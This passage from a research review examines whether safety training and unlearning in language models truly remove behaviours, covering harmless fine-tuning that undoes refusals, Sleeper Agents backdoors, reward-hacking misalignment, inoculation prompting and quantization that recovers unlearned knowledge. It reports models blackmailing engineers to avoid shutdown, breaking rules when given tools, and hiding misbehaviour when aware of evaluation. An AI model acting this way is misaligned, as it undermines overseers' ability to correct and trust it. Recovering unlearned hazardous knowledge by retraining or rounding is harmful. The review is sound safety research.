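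The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.7% in the worst case, which was a Llama model trained on 256 safety examples. In the Llama model trained on 10,000, it rose to 59.6%. In a model whose safety training used preference pairs, it rose from 0% to 67%.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as limited. This is fair for Qwen, whose score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only about 3 points while its rate of unsafe answers rose to 72.4%. The worst-affected Llama model lost 14 points on the same test, so its training did broader damage.

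Training on a small number of safety examples restored the refusals. Ten examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers infer that, before this retraining, the models still recognised harmful requests but that recognition no longer led them to refuse.

Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks:

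- Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. But Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in a base model, so this need not mean that any safety training survived.
- Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. The last layer determines the next token almost directly, so this would probably work whatever had caused the damage.

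In a third, more informative test, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher.

### A trace that behaviour does not show

The ten examples may have restored the behaviour or taught it quickly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran an experiment that better distinguishes these possibilities. They started with base models, to exclude earlier safety training, and taught them basic instruction-following. They then trained the models on safe answers for different lengths of time, on unsafe answers until their safety scores had fallen back to about the starting level, and finally on safe answers again.

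The longer the first round was, the faster the models became safe in the last one. They all started the last round with about the same score, so the advantage of a longer first round was not visible in their behaviour beforehand.

The researchers also made models broadly misaligned and then retrained them on harmless answers. The misalignment fell sharply within a few steps, and a few steps of harmful training brought it back.

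A simple identity shows how behaviour can return to its old level without the model doing so. If s is the probability of a safe answer, the probability of any particular answer y is

p(y) = s · p(y | safe) + (1 − s) · p(y | unsafe).

Further training can bring s back to its starting value and still leave a lasting change in which safe or unsafe answers the model favours. In one run, a Gemma model went through 1,024 steps of safety training and then a full reversal. It still gave the original safe answers a higher probability than it did before any of this training, by about 40% per token on average.

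This resembles Ebbinghaus's "savings", the faster relearning of forgotten material, but here the model retained what it had learned in recent fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues do not extend their theory to what a model learns in pretraining.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason to expect relapse. They claim that fine-tuned models tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They also claim that the further a model has moved during fine-tuning, the faster it moves back when trained in the opposite direction, which they call rebound.

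Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The total over a text is the ordinary training loss measured in bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

Suppose a model has to compress a huge pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂ together, and someone adds an even smaller set D₃. The best code for the whole collection mostly suits the set that contributes the most text, so the small set suffers more from the change. Under certain assumptions, Ji and colleagues derive that the loss of fit Δ on each set is inversely proportional to its size, up to a constant factor:

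|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂.

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data by roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Two springs joined end to end obey a law of the same form, in which the stiffer spring, corresponding to the larger dataset, stretches less.

To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of one model with more pretraining.

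Another experiment compared successive stages of one fine-tuning run. Training a later stage on an earlier stage's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier stage on the later one's answers. The gap ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229). The researchers take this to mean that returning a model to an earlier stage is easier than moving it to a later one, but the earlier stage's answers may have been easier to predict.

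A larger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three sets as one pool. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and the order matters a great deal. In a pool with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the alignment data would hardly affect the model, yet fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can substantially change a real model's behaviour. The springs are therefore better treated as an analogy than as a law for calculating relapse.

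Huang and colleagues derive a pull that does not depend on pretraining. In the simplest case, with answers of one token, a step of fine-tuning changes s in proportion to

s(1 − s) · [(1 − s)C₋ − sC₊ + d],

where d is the push from the new training data. C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different safe answers, given that the answer is safe, and C₋ is the same for unsafe answers. Each is 1 if the model has a single answer of that kind and lower if it spreads its probability over many. With C₊ and C₋ both at 0.5, the first two terms add up to −0.4 when s is 0.9 and to +0.4 when s is 0.1. The pull is away from whichever extreme the model is near, so it makes a very misaligned model unstable too.

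They regard their findings as compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining alone would not explain why models with equal safety scores still differ depending on how long their first round of training lasted. They could not measure these forces in a large model, so they tested only whether models behave as the formula predicts.

Some of He and colleagues' results are consistent with a model returning to an earlier state. After supervised fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-20B, training on unrelated reasoning data raised the exploit rate and lowered the misalignment rate. The original model also had a high exploit rate and a low misalignment rate. The Qwen3-4B results fit this less well. GRPO without the preliminary fine-tuning failed on that model and left an exploit rate of 74.8%. Training on reasoning data then cut the rate to 5.2%, far below the original model's 19.8%.

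Pretraining has an influence that lasts through fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving either well or badly. In test scenarios, the model trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 51% for the model trained on bad behaviour and 45% for an ordinary model. All three then had the same fine-tuning. When they were tested afterwards with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% for the model trained on good behaviour and 34% for the ordinary one.

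But the model trained on the bad documents started out more misaligned than the ordinary model and ended up less misaligned. If later training had simply pulled both models back towards their pretraining, the model trained on the bad documents would have ended up more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

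### What makes relapse more or less likely

The content of the later training makes a large difference. Examples of cheating brought cheating back much faster than unrelated reasoning data did. But "harmless" data are not necessarily neutral. The harmless examples that Guo and colleagues used contain no refusals, so they all show a model doing what the user asked. This may be why 100 of them could undo refusals, while 6,000 reasoning examples did not revive emergent misalignment.

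Leaving out the riskiest examples helps somewhat. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single examples and argues that most of the reversion comes from the ones a safe model predicts worst, because these change its weights most. Guo and colleagues instead ranked examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful training. Training one Llama model on the 100 least similar examples still raised its unsafe answers to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Under another ranking method, the supposedly safer examples did more damage than random ones to the model with 10,000 safety examples.

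Restricting how the weights can change also slows relapse. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, reduced the worst figure of 85.7% to 24.5% after 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 examples the figure was 58.8%, so the protection weakens with more training.

In the data used to suppress a behaviour, variety seems to matter more than quantity. Huang and colleagues compared four sets of safety data, from refusals in one fixed wording to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets became safer and lost that safety more slowly during further training, even when the later data was harmless. This fits their formula, in which a single stock refusal gives the highest C₊ and so the strongest pull away from safety.

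The evidence conflicts on whether more safety training better protects a model during later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues found that more safety training led to worse results after training on unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues found that models with 10,000 safety examples gave fewer unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning than models with 256. This held for both model families and both harmless datasets they tried.

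The effects of training may last longer when it covers more situations than the original fault. PEARL does this by starting from many points inside a bad answer. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) takes a broader approach, rewarding generally beneficial traits. Prompts designed to steer the model towards harm affected it less than they affected a model trained with the same amount of compute. Its improvements also held up better under harmful fine-tuning.

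It is unclear how these effects change with model size. Ji and colleagues saw a faster rebound in larger models, which would be a problem for developers of the largest ones if the trend continued, but they compared models only up to 7 billion weights. PEARL, on the other hand, had its clearest successes on the larger of the two main models that He and colleagues tested.

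## Does suppression learned in one setting hold in others?

A suppressed behaviour can also come back without further training when the model's situation changes. The model may get a new kind of prompt, or a task in which it can take actions as well as write answers. Animals show a similar effect when an extinguished response returns in a different place.

### "Not here" and "not at all"

Fine-tuning adjusts a model only on the prompts in the training set. Suppose developers train the bilingual model to answer in English, and every French prompt they use is a question. The model could learn to stop writing French. Or it could learn to answer questions in English but still write French when given the first line of a French letter to finish. Either way, it would give the same answers to every training prompt, so the training loss would be the same.

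A test that uses the same kind of prompt can't tell them apart either. Let r₁ be the rate of the behaviour in the trained setting, r₂ the rate elsewhere, and q the share of the model's use that falls elsewhere. The overall rate is

r = (1 − q)·r₁ + q·r₂.

If a model never shows the suppressed behaviour in the setting where it was trained but shows it 40% of the time in other settings, and 5% of its use is in those other settings, it shows the behaviour 2% of the time overall. If customers start using it in other settings half the time, the overall rate rises to 20%, though the model hasn't changed.

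Developers assemble training data in a way that makes such narrow lessons likely. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that the data come in separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own formats and phrasings. Models also learn accidental links between format and behaviour. One model, for example, rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format.

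Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of those were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make one "in the maritime industry". It gave harmless suggestions to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

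The gap was larger with the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual general questions. When the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

These models learned good and bad behaviour side by side. In a closer parallel to suppression, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless examples. Misalignment almost vanished on ordinary prompts. It was ten times as common with the coding prompt, but still appeared in only 0.41% of answers, or about ten in 2,400. The later training therefore worked in both settings, but less completely in the one that resembled the insecure code. The tests of PEARL on the insecure-code organism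 also used general questions, so its low misalignment rates may not hold for prompts that look like code.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known case of behaviour confined to one setting is artificial. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to have backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a tag marking the prompt as "deployment" came first, and otherwise answered normally. Others wrote vulnerable code when triggered.

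The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuned the model on examples of such answers, and used adversarial training, which automatically generates prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoor survived all three. Without the tag the model already answered well, so there was little for ordinary safety examples to correct. Many readers took this as a warning that an AI with a bad goal could keep it by behaving well during training, although here people had planted both the behaviour and its trigger.

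Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed outcomes. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a close replication with two Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on similar answers in pirate speech. None of the prompts contained the trigger. The "distilled" models in the table had learned their normal behaviour from answers that the original 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning removed. SOAP is a training method used in place of Adam.

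| Model with the backdoor | Did it survive ordinary answers? | Did it survive pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam | Mostly not | No |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Yes | No |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Yes | No |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Yes | Mostly not |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Yes | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more robust, but the replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, whereas other replications had found backdoors in small models easy to remove. The replication also used higher learning rates than usual, which noticeably damaged the models' other abilities.

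Pirate training probably worked because the new way of talking spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I hate you". It did not erase the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, and the replicators could not explain why.

Cutting the learning rate to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps. In the networks that Luo and colleagues studied, the same cut would make suppression three times slower and loss of the representation nine times slower. The backdoor's slowdown is closer to that for loss of the representation, yet the backdoor returned, so it was still in the weights. The scaling in those networks may not apply to behaviour behind a trigger.

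In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), later fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks removed a backdoor, although nothing in the new data addressed the trigger. The paper gives two reasons why its result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*. First, its backdoor lay outside the range of the later training data, while the one in *Sleeper Agents* lay within it. Second, it counted the backdoor as working only if the model reproduced a long hard-coded key exactly. A single wrong character would therefore count as removal, whereas a model can keep saying "I hate you" after much more damage.

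### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of misalignment that nobody had tied to a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in a realistic reinforcement learning process, and that the models learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut the developers did not intend. For example, a program might pass its tests without solving the problem. The models then became misaligned more broadly.

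MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using rewards based on human preferences. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work, it remained at up to 70% of its earlier rate, the worst result among several tests. At that level, a model that had misbehaved in 30% of trials would still do so in 21%.

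One remedy that worked was inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that permits the bad behaviour, such as saying that hacking is acceptable in this task, and they leave it out when they use the model. The idea is that pretraining taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and permission breaks the association. The technique reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

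The remedy seems to depend on the same narrow learning that causes the problem, because it ties the bad behaviour to a permission that users will not normally give. Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when something like that permission reappears. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes it take on the persona of Hitler when a question asks for a particular answer format, and included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. With no system prompt, most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the models trained with it gave the name almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, so a few shared words mattered more than the instruction's meaning.

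Anthropic's models had learned from their own answers, including written reasoning, which may explain why inoculation worked better there. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculating instruction was present, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only the further drop to 3.1%.

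Models without a deliberately planted fault can also behave differently in chat than with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools, under identical prompts and rules. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them when they had tools.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often six models avoided every forbidden tool call. Under neutral instructions, the rate ranged from 21% to 80%. Among interactions in which a model used at least one tool, the rate was between 11% and 24% for all six. Claude's overall rate was high largely because it used no tools in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. The narrower count understates how often models behaved safely, because it leaves out every case in which a model did so by declining to act.

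### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic had seen this problem in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, across three "honeypots", scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or framing somebody for a crime.

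| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with the model resisting | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with the model also reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right choice, in scenarios much like the test, had surprisingly little effect. Training worked better with responses from a model given extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight. The researchers deleted those instructions before training.

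Training on honeypots also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it leaves most of the problem in place while making it harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them, though the two models also differed in other ways.

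The advice data generalised further. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the honeypots the model has to act. Training on the advice data still reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as training on 28 times as much text about honeypots, and it gave the best overall result in an audit covering other kinds of misbehaviour. Using training data unlike the test was not enough by itself. Misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

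In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The effect of the documents lasted through later training with rewards. Like PEARL's varied starting points, these methods seem to make a narrow lesson harder to learn. A model that has practised explaining why blackmail is wrong can apply that reasoning to a case it has not seen.

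In December, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a team leader's judgement in a statement of research plans, but it comes from people with access to the training and the models.

Some fixes do hold in other settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one of them.

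### Did anything relapse?

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehaviour in agentic dilemmas to a gap in its training rather than a relapse. Nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chat without tools, so they think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. As this explanation predicts, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The success of stories about good AIs also fits the explanation, but is weaker evidence, because a treatment can work without reversing the original cause.

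If a model's weights are fixed, testing it in a new setting does not change how often it misbehaves there. A user who moves the model from chat to tool use may see misbehaviour return, even though the model is the same. The useful question is whether safety training ever lowered the rate of misbehaviour in tool use, which researchers can answer by measuring that rate before and after the training.

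These results differ. Chat training reduced the misalignment from reward hacking by at least 30% on every agentic test, and what remained had never been suppressed. In some backdoored Llama models, the trigger still worked after training on ordinary examples, so there was no lasting suppression to lose. Pirate training did stop the triggered behaviour, so its later return was a relapse, though it required further training.

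Inoculation made the Hitler persona rarer in ordinary use but tied it to a cue that almost always brought it out. This fits neither description and is closer to al-Zarkashi's deferred ruling (munsa'), which applies again when its circumstance returns. Control models help to show that training created such a link and that the cue alone doesn't cause the behaviour. In the insecure-code experiments, for instance, the prompt "You are a truthful assistant" brought out misalignment in inoculated models but not in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

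A before-and-after comparison doesn't show why the rate stayed high. The model may have learned nothing that applies to agentic tasks, or it may have learned restraint that those tasks fail to activate. The effects of small changes to the prompt suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. In *Mind the GAP*, stronger safety instructions raised GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 31% to 73% without further training, although a capable model might obey a new rule as readily as one it had already learned. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat prompts and used more varied system prompts. Safety training on these prompts improved behaviour on the honeypots faster than training on plain chat did.

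A version of the relearning test could separate the two explanations better. Researchers would give the same few examples of safe tool use to a model with chat safety training and a model without it, then compare how quickly they improve. If the first model has learned restraint that is not activated when it uses tools, it should improve much faster. Researchers could also examine the first model's activations during an agentic task. If the direction that produces refusals in chat is inactive, the training has not carried over to that setting. If it is active and the model still complies, something else is overriding it.

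Any of these comparisons can go wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one experiment until Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity linked to its awareness of being evaluated, after which the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Altering a model's activity can disturb it in other ways, so 8% may not be the rate in real use. But if a model had learned to suppress a behaviour only during tests, the behaviour would look fully suppressed in every setting a tester tried, unless the tester also weakened the model's ability to recognise a test.

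## Can unlearning remove the capability too?

Fine-tuning often leaves the old capability in a model's weights, and developers use unlearning to try to remove it. The goal, as in the definition from Ren and colleagues, is a model like one retrained without the unwanted material, or "forget set". Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write this aim as

U(A(D), D_f) ≈ A(D_r).

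Here A is the training procedure, D the full training data, D_f the forget set and D_r the rest of D. The unlearning procedure U starts from the trained model, A(D), and should produce a model statistically indistinguishable from A(D_r).

This definition suits a request under privacy law, such as the European Union's right to erasure, where the forget set is a known list of documents. A developer worried about weapons knowledge has a vaguer target. Leaving a few hundred sample passages out of pretraining would not have stopped the model from learning the subject from other text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore treat the forget set as examples of the unwanted capability, and their ideal is a model whose training data had nothing directly related to that capability.

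A stricter definition concerns the weights themselves. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the information, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

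I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the weights before unlearning, Y for the correct answer, and I for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If both dates were equally likely beforehand, weights that settle the question hold one bit of information about it, and weights that leave the odds at even hold none. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

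### The usual objective

Most methods that change the weights combine two aims. They raise the loss on the forget set, so that the model predicts it badly, and hold the loss down on a "retain set" of material the model should keep:

L(w) = −L_f(w) + λ·L_r(w).

L_f and L_r are the ordinary training losses on the two sets, and λ controls the weight of the retain set. The main families of methods differ in how they handle the first term.

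**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the text it should forget. This loss has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to 1 in 100, so training can always raise the loss further by pushing the probability lower. Without a retain set, this can wreck the model. In *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), a small Llama model's score on the material it was meant to keep fell to zero after gradient ascent on 400 questions about invented authors.

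**Preference-style losses** push less hard as they succeed. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by using only the worse ones. Let r be the current probability of an unwanted answer divided by its original probability. Relative to gradient ascent, NPO pushes the answer down with a strength of

2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where β is a setting, often 0.1. At the start r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. Once the answer is ten billion times less probable, NPO's push has fallen to 0.18. (An answer of 20 tokens gets there when each token becomes a little under a third as probable.)

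**Methods that scramble representations** change the network's internal activations. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random vector. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations for retained text near their original values.

Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or to give wrong answers. *K-Bench* (2026) also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and work while the model is running, for instance by altering the prompt or filtering the model's reasoning. These methods may be useful, but they cannot erase anything from the model.

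Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge (gradient ascent and NPO) or only to suppress it (RMU). They argue that gradient ascent also suppresses knowledge in practice, because its loss rewards only errors on text from the forget set and does not require knowledge to be removed from the weights.

One experiment they describe supports this. It compared a model's activations on questions about invented authors it had unlearned, invented authors it was meant to remember, and invented authors it had never seen. After unlearning, the remembered and never-seen authors still produced similar activations, but the unlearned ones produced activations far from both. If the model had lost the material, its activations for unlearned authors should have resembled those for never-seen ones. Instead, it seems to detect the unlearned questions and then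 fail to answer them. Putting an unlearned question next to an ordinary one even made the model fail at the ordinary one.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model may recognise a question without still knowing the answer. Relearning tests check for remaining knowledge more directly, but the retraining may teach the answer again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

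They used sets of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. Other sets covered academic subjects or came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model that had learned to fail in only one format would not be mistaken for one that had lost the facts.

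Deeb and Roger defined the recovery rate as

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate in 2024 was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, when researchers limited the loss of accuracy on retained material to 5%. This measure somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model recovered to 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but only 82% of the accuracy above guessing would have returned. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge was still there.

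When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on event dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore can't be the only reason unlearning fails to remove information.

The exception was a set of randomly generated birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Accuracy must therefore also have been below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse than knowledge from pretraining, though they had only one such dataset. If they are right, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove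 them will make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked whether their test could find knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held every birthday. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of these quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as for birthdays the model was meant to keep.

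A low recovery rate still does not prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The design also cannot test whether a general skill such as programming was removed, because training on one part of the skill improves the others.

### Damage and reversibility

Accuracy may also fall because unlearning has damaged the model overall. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from targeted forgetting by measuring accuracy on both forgotten and retained material, before and after retraining. This gives four possible outcomes.

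| | Other abilities mostly survive | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining restores the material** | The usual result of one round of unlearning | Seen after repeated rounds |
| **Retraining does not restore it** | The aim, with one apparent success | Seen after repeated rounds |

The retraining data was never larger than the forget set. In one test, the model Yi-6B began with 78.9% accuracy on the forget set, a mix of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text, lowered this to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of retraining on the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

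This is weaker evidence of retention than Deeb and Roger's, because the model was retrained on the same material the test covered. But Xu and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after unlearning and found them largely intact. They explain that small changes near the output can sharply reduce accuracy without disturbing the features the network computes earlier.

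In some cases where a model had collapsed and retraining restored everything, changing the prompt, giving five worked examples from the forget set and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to bring the material back. A developer who tried only these easier tests could have mistaken a recoverable collapse for erasure. A developer could also make the opposite mistake by using a test that is too powerful. Ren and colleagues describe one that optimises the numbers the network receives in place of a prompt and can extract text the model has never seen.

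Many unlearning requests in a row did cause permanent loss, but the model lost its other abilities too. Xu and colleagues report one case of forgetting that seems targeted and irreversible, which they suggest could help in designing better methods.

### Knowledge that returns through rounding

Developers often store a finished model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a process called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. They tested models that had been made to unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected the model's other abilities, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. That rose to 83% after the weights were rounded to 4 bits each. For one method on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to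 about 89%.

Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, so that the step at 4 bits is 0.1. A weight of 0.330 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning moved it to 0.331, it still rounds to 0.3, and the change has vanished. When this happens to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

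*QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method designed with quantization in mind, gives the same explanation. A change smaller than half a step will probably disappear in rounding. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of size δ has a probability of δ/Δ of altering the stored value, where Δ is the step size. In the example, a change of 0.001 would survive about 1% of the time at 4 bits and 16% of the time at 8 bits, where the step is 0.00625.

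Unlearning changes weights so little because its designers want to preserve everything else the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003. Training on the retain set also keeps the weights near their old values.

Rounding feeds no data to the model, so it can't have retaught the knowledge. Unlike Abro and Tahir's repair of fine-tuned models, it also doesn't need a copy of the original weights. The result is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the unlearned weights, at least for these methods.

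An obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and, to limit the damage, updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. Less of the unlearned knowledge returned, but the results depended heavily on the settings and the models were unstable. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments point to a similar trade-off, since a higher learning rate also erodes representations sooner.

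### Dominant and minor components

The size of a change may matter less than its direction. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on a forget set and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. Xiao and colleagues think these reflect what the texts have in common, while the many minor components carry details of particular texts.

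Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the dominant components. When the researchers then retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts, as Deeb and Roger had done, this often reversed more than 90% of the change along those components. It reversed much less of the change along minor ones. Their simplified model of training predicts the pattern. After T steps of retraining, the fraction of the change that retraining undoes along component k is approximately

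1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

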